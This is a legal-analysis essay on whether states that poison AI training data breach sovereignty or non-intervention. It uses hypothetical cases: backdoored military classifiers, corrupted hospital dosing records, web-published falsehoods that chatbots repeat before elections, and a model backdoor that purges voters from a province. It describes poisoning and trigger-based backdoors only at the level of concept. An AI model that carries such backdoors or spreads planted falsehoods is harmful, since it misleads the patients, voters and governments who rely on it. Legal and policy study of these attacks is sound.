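The UK would find no violation of sovereignty in any of these cases and would consider only whether there was a use of force or an unlawful intervention. The US has not said how it would decide. Its 2016 statement suggests it would be reluctant to find a violation in Case A before anything goes wrong, but does not rule one out in Case B if patients are hurt.

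Case D is difficult for pure sovereignty because the African Union's statement concerns *unauthorised* access, and the insider had a password and a reason to use it. The better view is that his employer authorised him to do his job, not to sabotage the project for a foreign government, but the statement does not mention insiders. The *Tallinn Manual* offers a simpler argument. Its experts all agreed that a state violates sovereignty if one of its organs carries out a cyber operation against another state while physically in that state's territory, though a few would make an exception for espionage. If the law attributes the insider's acts to the foreign state, the victim could compare him to an agent sent across the border. The comparison is imperfect because a bribed employee is not an organ of the state that pays him.

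### Does a backdoored model still function?

Suppose the contractor in Case A has trained its classifier, and it passes every ordinary test. Under the effects-based approach, the victim must say what it has lost. Its best answer is that it ordered a system to recognise hostile vehicles and received one that cannot recognise a particular type. The classifier is defective even before it is used, just as a smoke alarm that sounds when tested but doesn't react to burning plastic is defective before there is a fire.

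The argument is harder to make for a true backdoor, such as the one that makes the air defence model ignore certain aircraft, because that model has so far correctly detected every aircraft it has encountered. The victim could reply that the backdoor makes the model defective even if it is never triggered. But in a close parallel, the *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree whether merely placing malicious software in a system violates sovereignty if it has no other effect, as Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* notes.

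Kurosaki accepts that a defender of the effects-based approach could call a backdoored model impaired from the moment of poisoning. He objects that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until the harm appears, perhaps years later, so the rule would protect the victim only after the harm. This objection is overstated, because a comparison with a cleanly trained model can reveal the impairment, and an engineer who learns the trigger can test the model with it in a laboratory. The obstacle is discovering the poison, which is also an obstacle under pure sovereignty, because a state can't complain of a break-in it hasn't noticed. Pure sovereignty does have an advantage once the victim discovers the break-in, because the victim can rely on the server's logs and needn't prove anything about the model.

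Costa Rica's definition of lost functionality is the most helpful to the victim. *Costa Rica's Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* treats functionality as lost if the operating system or database on which the infrastructure relies "stops functioning as intended". A dataset with false labels can no longer do what the contractor intended, which was to train an accurate classifier, although the database still works in the sense that it stores and returns records. Costa Rica's example is ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, so it had a more visible failure in mind. It also calls malware inside a network a "latent threat", but concludes only that espionage may violate sovereignty in some circumstances.

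On balance, a poisoned model is impaired if a controlled test can show that it can't do something its owner built it to do. That is a reasonable reading of "functionality", but no government has adopted it for training data. A state accused of planting a backdoor would also point out that the experts couldn't agree about malware.

### Must anyone delete data or replace a system?

The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that loss of functionality counts as damage but disagreed about how much loss is enough. Under one proposal, the loss counts only if the victim has to reinstall the operating system or other software, but not all the experts accepted this. Having to retrain a model would meet even that test, or come close, because retraining replaces the model's parameters.

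Governments have since described less drastic losses. Norway gives the example of malicious software that encrypts data and makes them unusable for a substantial period. The data still exist and the machines are intact, so a loss can count even if no data are deleted and no equipment needs replacing. Slovenia, in a position published in 2026, includes both temporary and permanent loss of functionality, but only if the operation was meant to cause such harm.

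Austria's example is the closest to Case B. In Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)*, a state breaks into the computer system of another state's foreign ministry to spy. When the ministry finds out, it has to shut down the whole system, set up a temporary alternative, and clean and restore the original. Austria says this violates sovereignty. A hospital network that discovers poisoned records would likewise have to switch off its dosing model, go back to calculating doses by hand, and repair the data. Under Austria's approach, the target state could claim a violation even if every patient had recovered.

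The weakness of this approach is that the result may depend on how cautious the victim is. One hospital might shut the model down for six months, while another might keep using it and have a pharmacist check each dose. Austria partly addresses this problem by supposing that the ministry is *required* to shut down, which excludes needless shutdowns. A court would still have to decide what precautions a sensible hospital would take with a model it no longer trusted.

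In Case D the accused state would say the language model never worked and so had no functionality to lose. The victim should answer that the insider damaged the dataset, which was fit for training before he degraded it. Slovenia's position supports this answer because Slovenia counts data, along with software, among the components of cyberspace. Unlike a use of force, a violation of sovereignty does not require harm comparable to violence, and the loss of a year's work and $200 million is well above any plausible threshold. That loss and the insider's presence inside the project make Case D a fairly strong claim.

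### Is a hospital's model part of governing?

In Case B, whether the hospital performs a governmental function matters only if nobody is hurt. If a wrong dose injures a patient, the injury is enough to violate the target state's sovereignty. The Czech list of violations, for instance, requires physical damage to be "significant" but adds no such condition to death or injury.

Public and private hospitals treat patients in much the same way, so it is difficult to call the choice of a warfarin dose *inherently* governmental, even in a public hospital. Costa Rica counts a state's response to a health emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic as an inherently governmental function, which is a better candidate because only a government can order a quarantine. The Czech Republic treats damage to infrastructure as a violation if it has a significant impact on public health, whether or not the infrastructure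 serves a governmental function. That test would cover a poisoned model used across a national health service more easily than one that affected 40 people.

Norway's position protects the victim state more. It covers altering data so as to interfere with the delivery of social services, whether the function is performed by a national ministry, a local authority or a private body with delegated powers. A Norwegian lawyer could argue that publicly funded health care is a social service, though Norway's list doesn't mention hospitals. The narrower reading, which treats ordinary dosing as medical work even in a public building, seems to fit the word "inherently" better.

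Defence is plainly a governmental function, so Case A fits this part of the test better. It doesn't matter that a private contractor owns the server, because both Norway and Slovenia say that sovereignty extends to private infrastructure. But states within the effects-based group differ about how far the interference must go:

- **Slovenia** says that an unauthorised intrusion that affects data essential for governmental functions may be a violation. The altered labels might be enough by themselves.
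- **Norway** refers to altering data so as to interfere with "key national defence activities". The victim would have to connect the labels to such an activity.
- **The Czech Republic** requires the operation to disrupt the function significantly. An unused classifier has not disrupted anything.

Even under Slovenia's wording, the victim would have to argue that the labels for one type of vehicle in one contractor's dataset are "essential". That argument would be stronger if the classifier were used to guard a border than if it were one of a dozen prototypes.

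### Data on somebody else's territory

Sovereignty is tied to territory, but training data are often stored outside the country that uses them. Partly for this reason, the Dutch government accepts that the rule's boundaries are not yet settled, in a text that Cyber Policy Portal reproduces. Suppose the hospitals in Case B keep their records with an American cloud company whose servers are in Ireland. On the African Union's approach, the agents who alter the records violate Irish sovereignty as soon as they enter a server there, even though Ireland has lost nothing and may never find out.

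The hospitals' own state has a weaker claim. The African Union says that an operation on infrastructure in one country *may* breach another country's sovereignty if it causes effects there such as "loss or impairment of functionality". That state must therefore prove effects, as it would under the effects-based approach, and it faces the same difficulties with backdoors that have not been triggered. A government that wants the full protection of pure sovereignty therefore has a legal reason to store its training data on its own territory.

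Austria has proposed a partial solution. Some states keep copies of government data in "data embassies", which are data centres in another country that a treaty protects somewhat like diplomatic archives. Austria says that destroying government data there may violate the sovereignty of both the host state and the state that owns the data. According to Just Security, it is the first state to say so. The proposal covers the destruction of government data, so a lawyer would have to extend it to a contractor's images or to records that somebody secretly altered.

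A state could also argue that poisoning violates its sovereignty by interfering with its governmental functions. If its army depends on a dataset stored abroad, poisoning that dataset still interferes with its defence. The argument is good in principle, because the reason for protecting governmental functions has little to do with where a machine is. But Norway, which gives the fullest account of those functions, begins from operations that manifest themselves on the victim's territory, so the victim should stress the effect on its army at home.

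Poisoning by publication involves no unauthorised access. In Case C, any cross-border access is by the developers, whose own crawlers visit the poisoner's websites and copy the articles. The African Union's rule therefore doesn't apply. The Czech example of the public website, applied to the crawlers, supports the same result, since fetching a page that its owner has made public is not an intrusion. Planting comments on other people's websites is less clear, because automated posting may break a site's terms of use, although a site that invites comments has given at least some permission to post.

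Of the strict statements, only France's might cover Case C, because it refers to any effects produced on French territory by digital means. A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood to a voter in Lyon produces an effect in France. But on that literal reading, a foreign government would also breach French sovereignty whenever its website changed a French reader's mind, which France can hardly have meant. Even for operations directed at computers, it is unclear which effects count. Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* asks whether just slowing a system down would be enough.

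Under the effects-based approach, Case C is not a violation on the basis of damage or lost functionality, because the chatbot still works and repeats what it learned from the web, as its developer designed it to. A claim would have to depend on the connection with an election. Costa Rica lists interference with democratic processes as a violation that requires no effect on hardware or software. If only access and territory count, however, the publisher in Case C has not violated any state's sovereignty.

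### The AI sovereignty paradox

Kurosaki argues that AI has changed what powerful states need from the sovereignty rule. Each government has had to choose between protecting its own networks and being free to operate in foreign ones. The UK and the United States chose freedom, which made sense while their main worry was losing access to foreign networks. They now have AI systems and data that they badly want to protect, and the legal positions that protect their spies leave those assets exposed.

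His evidence is mostly about policy. A British government plan describes AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". When the United States briefly placed export controls on the parameters of advanced models, it stated officially that controlling their spread was necessary for national security, though it rescinded the controls in May 2025. Since December 2025 it has led Pax Silica, an initiative whose 24 signatories, including the UK, Japan and Australia, undertake to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". An executive order of June 2026 directs US federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems.

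His argument is most persuasive when he applies it to military allies. In April 2023 the UK hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones shared data and engineers retrained the drones' AI models while they were in flight. If an adversary had poisoned that data without causing a crash, the UK could not have called the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty, because the UK says no separate rule of sovereignty exists. It could have argued that the poisoning was an unlawful intervention, which it defines broadly, but probably not if the poisoning was too minor to be coercive or had not yet had any effect.

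However, pure sovereignty would not solve as much of the problem as Kurosaki suggests. To show that poisoning is practical, he cites the $60 attack on image datasets, which relies on lapsed web addresses and needs no unauthorised access. A strict rule against unauthorised access would leave that attack lawful, along with planted articles and edits to Wikipedia. The rule would protect a contractor's domestic server but not the web text on which large language models mostly depend.

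Kurosaki says that Washington's legal position conflicts with its policy and that it can't put off the choice much longer, though he doesn't say it must adopt the strict rule. The conflict is real, but governments live with such conflicts for decades. A state can guard its own secrets and steal other people's without thinking that international law governs either activity.

### Is customary law moving his way?

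Kurosaki also claims that customary international law appears to be moving towards pure sovereignty. Such a change would require both state practice and *opinio juris*, the acceptance that the practice is law. He relies on the positions of the African Union and Austria, and on scholars including Terry, who thinks the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach lacks enough support to count as custom.

The policy documents are weak evidence of *opinio juris*. A government that tightens security at its data centres or controls exports hasn't said that a foreign state acts unlawfully by gaining access to those centres. Kurosaki concedes that domestic legislation does not establish *opinio juris* on its own. He hopes that the justifications behind it, especially claims to sovereign control over data, will come to be accepted as evidence. They may, but that is a prediction, and he identifies no government that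 has accused another of violating its sovereignty by poisoning data.

Actual conduct is a greater problem, because states break into one another's networks all the time. Kurosaki answers with the *Nicaragua* judgment, under which a state that breaks a rule weakens it only by claiming to act lawfully, not by denying the act. China denied taking the background records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion. But such denials are ambiguous, because a spy agency would deny a lawful operation too. Some states also claim that their conduct is lawful. The US legal adviser argued in 2016 that intelligence collection abroad is so common that custom cannot prohibit it as such, and Just Security reports that Canada and New Zealand have taken the same view of pure espionage. Under the *Nicaragua* test, these statements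 count against the strict rule.

Terry also cites China and Russia to strengthen the case, since their practice matters as major cyber powers. Both rejected the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, arguing that one of its articles violates sovereignty because it lets a state, in certain circumstances, access data in another state without that state's consent. He infers that they support pure sovereignty generally. An objection to a treaty about criminal investigations is weak evidence for that, although China has also said that no state should engage in cyber espionage against another.

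Recent positions are also divided. The African Union's text carries weight because it represents 55 states, but it is a single document and says that their views may evolve. The Czech position of 2024 and the Slovenian one of 2026 both keep a threshold for violations. Austria goes further than the *Tallinn Manual* on espionage, but according to Just Security it is unclear whether Austria regards every unauthorised intrusion as a violation. Kasper and Veersalu found that most NATO allies would not treat negligible effects as a breach. States seem to be split into two large groups, each issuing more statements of its own view, rather than moving towards one rule.

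The UK's position has changed. Most states that have taken a view accept that sovereignty is a rule, and the serious dispute is now about its threshold. For data poisoning, that dispute may be easier to settle than Kurosaki's argument implies, because he treats stealing a model and poisoning one as one problem, although theft only copies data while poisoning changes them. Governments that want to keep spying could therefore reject the African Union's rule on access and still agree that secretly altering important data on another state's territory is unlawful, even before anyone can measure the harm. Norway and Slovenia are already close to this position where the data serve a governmental function. Such a rule would cover Case A from the day the agents changed the labels. It would not prohibit GCHQ from reading foreign files, but a government following Conti's advice to covertly poison its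 rivals' data could no longer lawfully do so by breaking in.

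## Is it comparable to interfering in an election?

Case C involves no violence, and the publisher never enters anyone's computers, so the victim state's best argument is that the false claims reached its voters just before an election. Most governments that give examples of unlawful intervention by computer mention elections, so their statements are the closest guide to the case.

### Stopping a vote or changing the count

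Two days after the 2016 US presidential election, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, gave a speech on the law of cyber operations. He said that an operation that interferes with another country's ability to hold an election, or manipulates its results, would be "a clear violation of the rule of non-intervention". He also described the rule as relatively narrow (CCDCOE, *National position of the United States of America (2016)*).

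American officials repeated the sentence in 2020 and 2021, and Israel has endorsed it. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* collects similar statements from other governments. The UK's examples include disrupting vote-counting systems to change the outcome and making systems fail so that people can't register. Canada describes an operation that disables an election commission days before the vote, stops a significant number of people from voting and influences the result. New Zealand refers to manipulating the tally or depriving "a significant part of the electorate" of the ability to vote. Australia, Norway and the Czech Republic also say that tampering with election systems to alter results is intervention.

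In all these examples the foreign state gets its way without persuading anyone. If hackers change the vote count, the result no longer depends on what the voters thought.

Egan's sentence did not clearly cover what Russia had just done. Fidler recounts in *The U.S. Election Hacks, Cybersecurity, and International Law* that the United States accused Russia in October 2016 of hacking political organisations and leaking what it found to influence the election, and imposed sanctions that December. The leaks may have influenced voters without altering any ballots. International lawyers disagreed about whether Russia had broken the law, according to Ohlin in *Did Russian Cyber-Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law*. President Obama said only that Russia had breached "established international norms of behavior". His wording matters because Egan's speech had distinguished binding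 law from voluntary norms.

### Where agreement ends

Governments disagree about foreign messages meant to change voters' minds. The table lists some of the positions that CCDCOE collects and shows how each would apply to the false claims in Case C.

| State | When messages can be a prohibited intervention | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Not if they are propaganda, criticism or persuasion, unless they break another rule, such as the ban on inciting genocide | Outside |
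| Denmark | Only if the effort compels rather than influences, and aims at a decisive impact | Probably outside |
| Norway | Not if they merely persuade, but leaking hacked documents to sway an election counts | Outside, because nobody hacked anything |
| Germany | If they incite unrest that hampers voting, badly erode trust in the political system or deter large groups from voting | Only with such effects |
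| Poland | If a large, targeted campaign causes harm such as civil unrest that forces the state to respond | Probably only with such effects |
| Costa Rica | If a campaign seeks to mislead voters about the vote, the candidates, the polls or the results | Covered |
| Iran | If a state manipulates public opinion just before an election or sends mass messages to affect the result | Covered |

Two states, Costa Rica and Iran, are too few to establish a customary rule against electoral lies. But the positions of Germany and Poland show that a disinformation campaign can be an intervention if its consequences are serious enough. Italy took no firm position in 2021 and asked for more study of operations that manipulate voting behaviour. A committee of experts concluded in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026) that many practices governments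 call foreign information manipulation may fall outside the rule on intervention as states now understand it.

### Can deceiving voters be coercion?

Ohlin, an American law professor, thinks Russia's 2016 campaign was not coercive because "deception is not the same thing as coercion" (quoted in Lipovský, 2024, *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*). Russian staff posed online as American activists, but in his view the people who read their posts were still free to vote as they liked.

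Schmitt argues that the disguise itself took away voters' freedom of choice, because they could not fairly evaluate what they were told without knowing that it came from a foreign power. Lipovský, who teaches law in Prague, builds on this argument. A democracy chooses its representatives through its voters, so a foreign state that covertly changes how they vote may make the country accept leaders it would not otherwise have chosen. The pressure can fall on citizens rather than on the government, because most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts accepted an indirect causal link. Lipovský would also judge coercion by an operation's scale and effects, not by its method.

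Schmitt explains why a disguised message is worse than an open one, but he doesn't show that it takes away the voter's power to choose. Someone who reads an anonymous leaflet can still doubt it, check it or throw it away. Lipovský admits that state practice does not yet confirm his reading, and presents it partly as a recommendation to governments. For now, Ohlin's view is closer to the law most states accept.

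The same dispute arises over Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that ran from 2022 to 2024 and tried to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Its operators copied the websites of *Le Monde*, *The Guardian* and *Der Spiegel*, filled the copies with misleading articles and spread the articles on social media. *Disinformation in cyberspace* (Pijpers, 2025) examines whether the campaign broke international law, assuming that Russia was responsible.

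Pijpers, who works at the Netherlands Defence Academy, divides sovereignty into territorial integrity and political independence. The cloned websites damaged no equipment and so did not violate territorial integrity. (If Russian officials had painted the 250 or so Stars of David that appeared on buildings in Paris in October 2023, he would consider that a violation, because the officials would have been acting on French soil.) A state can violate political independence without causing any damage, by interfering with governmental functions such as elections. In Pijpers's view, a state does this if it uses trickery to discourage people from voting or to distort their ability to make a free and fair choice. He concludes that Doppelgänger violated the sovereignty of countries such as France and Germany.

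He is more doubtful about intervention. The campaign was deliberate and concerned foreign policy, which belongs to the reserved domain, but he thinks it "would be a stretch" to say that it left French or German voters no choice. The campaign might become coercive if it surged during an election, and it might already be an intervention under the UK's broader "freedom of control" view.

This analysis is weakest on whether Doppelgänger interfered with a governmental function. Canada's list of such functions, in Cyber Law Toolkit, includes the "administration of elections", meaning the work of officials who keep the register, run polling stations and count votes. Doppelgänger did not stop officials from doing this work. It is citizens, not the government, who decide which candidate to support. Pijpers's conclusion therefore depends on extending the protected function from running an election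 to the public debate before it. A government could reasonably argue for that extension, but few have clearly adopted it.

### Case C, changed three ways

**A slanted view of a candidate.** Suppose the 3 million articles contain nothing false, but they report a candidate's failures at length and ignore her successes, and the chatbots pick up the bias. This is persuasion, which the Czech, Danish, Canadian and Norwegian positions exclude from the rule on intervention. Even Costa Rica requires an attempt to mislead, though a very selective account might qualify. Iran's wording could cover the articles. Pijpers might find a breach of sovereignty, but only if the state hid its role. The better view is that the state has broken no rule. Its intention would also be hard to prove, because ordinary state media can slant a model without anyone planning it.

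**The wrong polling date.** Now suppose the articles repeatedly give a false election date, and a chatbot passes it on to voters. This is possible in countries that fix election dates years ahead, although a chatbot that searches the web would often find the right date. The falsehood is about how to vote rather than whom to vote for, and someone who believes it may miss the chance to vote.

The claim of intervention is much stronger here. Costa Rica expressly counts misleading people "about the vote itself" as intervention, Germany includes deterring significant groups from voting, and New Zealand's rule on depriving people of the vote arguably covers doing so by deception. The operation might also violate sovereignty, because election officials have to tell the public when to vote and the false date undermines that work.

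How many people must miss the election? Suppose that 2 million voters ask a chatbot for the date, it gives 5% of them the wrong one, and a fifth of those rely on it and stay at home:

2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 20,000 lost votes.

In an electorate of 30 million, 20,000 people are about 0.07%, which is hardly "a significant part". But they may be a significant number under Canada's wording, especially if they mostly support one party and the margin is 10,000 votes. The operation is probably a prohibited intervention if the state meant to keep many people from voting, but only arguably one if the error affected only a few answers.

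Suppose an election authority uses a language model to compare its voter roll with records of deaths and changes of address. A foreign state has published text that plants a backdoor in the model, triggered by the name of a province where the opposition is strong. The model wrongly marks 40,000 residents as dead or moved, and officials remove them from the roll.

This is the clearest breach of the three. The state has prevented people from voting rather than persuaded them, and almost every government with a view on election tampering regards that as intervention. It has also interfered with the administration of elections, which violates sovereignty on Canada's approach even if every computer still works. These positions depend on what happens to the election, so the state is still responsible if it never broke into a system. It is also responsible even though officials chose to trust the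 model, if it expected them to use it, just as the hospital's staff were expected to use the dosing model.

If officials notice the error and restore the names in time, the poisoning could still be a prohibited intervention without violating sovereignty, even though intervention is the graver breach. The African Union and Costa Rica both say that an unsuccessful attempt can be a prohibited intervention. But on Canada's approach, an operation violates sovereignty only if it has significant harmful effects on a governmental function, and a quickly corrected list may have none.

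### What does a chatbot change?

In an ordinary propaganda campaign, a state publishes a message and a voter reads it. In Case C, there is a developer and a model between the state and the voter, which affects the legal claim in four ways.

A chatbot that has learned a claim from a state newspaper repeats it in its own words, usually without identifying the source, so its users, unlike the newspaper's readers, often can't see who published it. Intermediate sources can hide the origin further. DFRLab found 922 Russian, 580 Ukrainian and 133 English Wikipedia entries that relied on Pravda network sites. A model trained on one of those entries learns the claim from Wikipedia rather than directly from the Pravda network.

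This strengthens the victim's claim on Schmitt's theory, because voters can't allow for the bias of a source they don't know about. But the accused state can answer that it published openly and that its name was lost in training. Doppelgänger's operators, by contrast, faked their identity themselves. The concealment argument is therefore strongest when a state disguises its websites, or when documents show that it was counting on chatbots to hide its role.

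The same articles can enter models that people use all over the world. A wide audience adds to the operation's scale, but overall it weakens the claim of unlawful intervention, because it is harder to show that the state meant to coerce a particular country, as Germany and New Zealand require. The content may make up for this, since a false story in Slovak about a Slovak candidate is obviously meant for Slovaks.

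A developer chooses whether to train on the articles and can filter them out. The Czech Republic and Romania both look for a causal link between the operation and its effect on the target state, and the developer's choice makes that link less direct. This weakens the claim but doesn't defeat it, because a state that publishes material for crawlers expects developers to collect it, and because a developer can't consent on behalf of the target state.

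**The effects are hard to measure.** An investigator can count a chatbot's false answers but can't easily tell how many votes they changed, because a voter who changed her mind may also have watched a debate and argued with her brother that week. For intervention, this is mainly a problem of evidence, since an attempt may be enough. The victim still has to show that the operation was capable of coercing it, and weak effects in tests make that harder. The difficulty is greater for sovereignty, because the victim usually has to prove actual interference with a governmental function.

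It is easier to prove that an election was cancelled than that propaganda changed voters' minds. Lipovský notes that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election because of foreign interference. A state that has to repeat a vote can point to the cost and delay. The accused government would reply that the court, not the propaganda, cancelled the election. A ruling under a national constitution also doesn't settle whether another state broke international law.

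### The legal standing of the Pravda network

Under these tests, a victim state would have a weak case over the Pravda network. Pulse-Z cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's finding that the network's output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000, but publishing many articles isn't coercion. Most governments would call the articles propaganda, and a victim would need to connect them to a particular election and to serious consequences there.

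Evidence of purpose is also weaker than it was for the 2016 US election. Wheatley's *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy* cites a US intelligence finding that Russia wanted to help Donald Trump against Hillary Clinton and undermine Americans' faith in democracy. The evidence that the Pravda network aims to influence chatbots is circumstantial, and even that aim would not prove an intention to coerce a government.

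Reports about the network also do not clearly distinguish training from retrieval. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes a NewsGuard statement that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots.

For the rule on intervention, it hardly matters whether a chatbot learned a false polling date in training or found it online that morning, because the voter is equally misled. Retrieval is easier to prove, since the chatbot may display a link to the page. A government preparing a case against the network should therefore save answers that cite the network's sites during an election campaign, rather than wait for proof that a model trained on them. On the public evidence, the government could use Pijpers's approach to make an arguable claim of interference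 with its political independence, but not a convincing claim of prohibited intervention.

### Would a broader rule do more harm than good?

Governments have long tried to influence people in other countries. They run foreign-language broadcasters, fund civic groups abroad and comment on other countries' elections. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Administration Tells Embassies to Rein in Criticism of Foreign Elections* reports that American officials have often publicly backed election monitors' criticism, although embassies now need Washington's permission to do so. Lipovský suggests that states paid little legal attention to propaganda because it was once hard to deliver without entering the target's territory. That can only be part of the explanation, because radio stations broadcast across borders for decades before the internet.

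Under a rule against foreign disinformation, someone would have to decide what is false, and the government that feels injured would usually decide first. Iran's wording could cover a foreign state broadcaster that sends accurate election news to large numbers of Iranians, if Tehran said the aim was to affect the result. China's position, in Cyber Law Toolkit, is that states should not use information technology to undermine one another's "political, economic and social stability". A government could apply those words to a true story about corruption. In July 2026 China also proposed a principle of "digital sovereignty" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). By contrast, Egan said in 2016 that governments violate human rights law when they block websites simply for criticising a leader or policy.

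Supporters of a broader rule can fairly answer that it would restrain governments, not citizens. The Council of Europe study says that foreign manipulation campaigns are not a legitimate exercise of human rights, but that people who repeat a campaign's message do not automatically lose protection. Voters also have rights, and Amnesty International cites the standard that they should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind".

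This answer works better for the legal rule than for its enforcement. To stop Case C, the target government would probably press developers to exclude certain websites or change certain answers. It would then be deciding what its own citizens' chatbots may learn. Pijpers recalls that journalists protested when the EU blocked the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. Readers could at least see that those outlets had gone, but it would be much harder for them to notice that a developer had removed a source from a training set.

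The objection is strong against a ban on slanted coverage and fairly strong against a ban on false claims about candidates, because such claims are often mixed with opinion. It is weak against a ban on deliberately spreading false information about when, where or how to vote. Election officials can confirm the correct date, and nobody needs to publish a wrong one to take part in a debate. Governments that want clearer law could start by stating that deliberately spreading false voting information is a prohibited intervention, even if the foreign state only published it and a chatbot passed it on to voters.

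In May 2026 European ministers asked for proposals for negotiating a wider legal instrument, possibly a framework convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2026). The experts who did the preparatory work favoured focusing on resilience and cooperation, and reported that member states disagreed about making such conduct a crime. A convention would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, is unlikely to join.

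## Is it closer to espionage or to sabotage, and does the label matter?

A government accused of poisoning training data would do best to call the operation espionage. Most governments with a published view condemn at least some kinds of election interference, but many think international law doesn't prohibit peacetime spying, so the accused government might not have to justify the operation if it counted as spying.

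The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that customary international law contains no general ban on espionage, but Rule 32 of the Manual adds that the method used to spy may still be unlawful. According to the think tank interface, the experts also noted that one unlawful aspect makes the whole cyber espionage operation unlawful. An agent who sets fire to a building to distract the guards can't excuse the fire by saying he only wanted to copy a file. Governments have obvious reasons not to ban espionage itself, since nearly all of them spy and accurate information about a rival's weapons can prevent an accidental war.

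Terry rejects the traditional view. He starts from the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. He argues that an agency that copies files from a foreign server is exercising state power there, and that the local authorities would often need a court order to read the same files. Defenders of spying would therefore have to prove that states have created an exception for it. This is harder to prove because the African Union treats unauthorised access as unlawful whatever the intruder does next.

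Austria is more cautious, saying in the text on Cyber Law Toolkit that cyber espionage, including industrial espionage against companies, "may" violate sovereignty. Just Security calls this a clear departure from how states usually treat the subject. Austria's position would help the victim in Case A, whose server belongs to a private contractor. But this tentative statement and one regional declaration have not overturned the traditional view, which the United States, Canada and New Zealand still defend.

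### From copying to changing

Case A begins as espionage. The agents get into the contractor's server, find the dataset and work out which labels matter. If they had only copied the images, the contractor would have lost a secret but kept a sound dataset. Instead, they corrupt the dataset by relabeling 2,000 images.

The usual reasons for tolerating espionage don't cover that last step. Agents learn nothing about the other side's weapons by changing a data label, and the change can't reassure anyone. Governments that defend spying also limit their defense to "pure" espionage, meaning the collection of information.

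Costa Rica points out that investigators often can't tell a data-gathering operation from one meant to interfere with a government's work. This gives a victim good reason to be alarmed by any intrusion, but it doesn't make the two operations the same.

Austria also says the law of state responsibility can't justify placing "logic bombs", hidden code that does harm when a certain condition occurs, in another state's networks as a preventive measure. Just Security infers that Austria must regard planting one as a breach, since a state needs a justification only for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Austria doesn't say so explicitly, but the inference is sound. A backdoor planted through training data works in much the same way, so Austria would probably object to that too.

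### Sabotage without a rule of its own

Sabotage is the better comparison, because a data poisoner, like a saboteur, wants something to fail. Corn and Jensen classify data poisoning as cyber sabotage. They argue in Articles of War that, as with espionage, nobody can identify a rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, so its legality depends on the means and the effects. They also show that states have long practised sabotage. German agents blew up war supplies in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, and both superpowers used sabotage during the Cold War.

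Corn and Jensen are right that no general rule singles out sabotage. But no general rule singles out arson by foreign agents either, and the agents still violate the sovereignty of the country where they light the fire. Corn and Jensen test poisoning only against the rules on force and intervention, and conclude that an operation that breaks neither "would not otherwise be barred by international law". A government that accepts sovereignty as a binding rule will think they have left out the victim's best claim.

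In the *Lotus* case, the judges said that restrictions on a state's independence should not be presumed. Lawyers often cite the case for the view that states may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. But the judges also set the territorial limit on which Terry relies, that a state needs a rule allowing it to act on another state's territory. An American agency that publishes corrupted images on its own website can therefore argue that no rule restricts it, but it would need a rule that allows it to send an agent into a Chinese laboratory.

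The history of sabotage doesn't establish that permission, because it shows only that states do these things, not that they consider them lawful. Corn and Jensen's comparison with espionage fails on this point. The United States has argued openly that international law doesn't prohibit spying as such, but they cite no government that claims a right to sabotage other countries in peacetime.

### Faulty chips for the KGB

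The United States has at least twice tried to weaken a rival by letting it acquire false technical material. The earlier operation followed from the Farewell Dossier, about 4,000 documents that a KGB colonel code-named Farewell gave to French intelligence in 1981. They showed how a KGB unit called Line X was collecting Western technology and what it still wanted.

In *Duping the Soviets*, published in a CIA journal, Weiss (1996) recalls suggesting to the CIA's director in January 1982 that the United States supply the goods on the KGB's list, altered so that they would look genuine on arrival but fail later. According to Weiss, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He expected the plan to work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets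 would then distrust everything Line X had collected.

The chip sabotage closely resembles data poisoning. The chips had to pass inspection and then fail in service, just as a poisoned model has to pass its tests and then fail in use. The victim's doubts were also part of the damage.

Corn and Jensen add that doctored American software led to "a major pipeline disaster". The story comes from Thomas Reed, a former National Security Council official, who published it in 2004. In his account, the CIA programmed stolen control software to run normally for a while and then raise the pressure until the welds burst, causing an explosion visible from space.

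The evidence for this is poor. Weiss mentions turbines but no explosion. The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* quotes Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the likely region. He knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April. A pipe that workers had failed to weigh down rose out of a marsh in the daytime warmth, shrank in the cold at night and snapped. Nobody was hurt, and the pipeline served a Russian city, not Western Europe.

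The dates support the KGB veteran, though he has his own reasons to deny that the CIA fooled his service. Reed said the software ran for four or five months before it went wrong, and Weiss made his proposal only in January, so the software can't have caused an explosion in April. Reed's book puts the blast in the summer, which would have been possible only if the CIA had delivered the software very quickly. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, retells the explosion as fact, but he says in his notes that versions of the story date it anywhere from April to Halloween. He also quotes the scholar Thomas Rid, who considers the evidence too thin to prove that a logic bomb worked.

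A lawyer can therefore cite the Farewell operation as a precedent for supplying defective technology, but not for blowing up a pipeline with software. Even then, the precedent has limited legal weight. Weiss wrote that the Soviets never detected the programme. Oleson reports that they eventually realised the goods they had stolen were bogus, but a government is unlikely to complain publicly about defects in stolen technology. Soviet silence is therefore weak evidence that Moscow accepted the practice as lawful.

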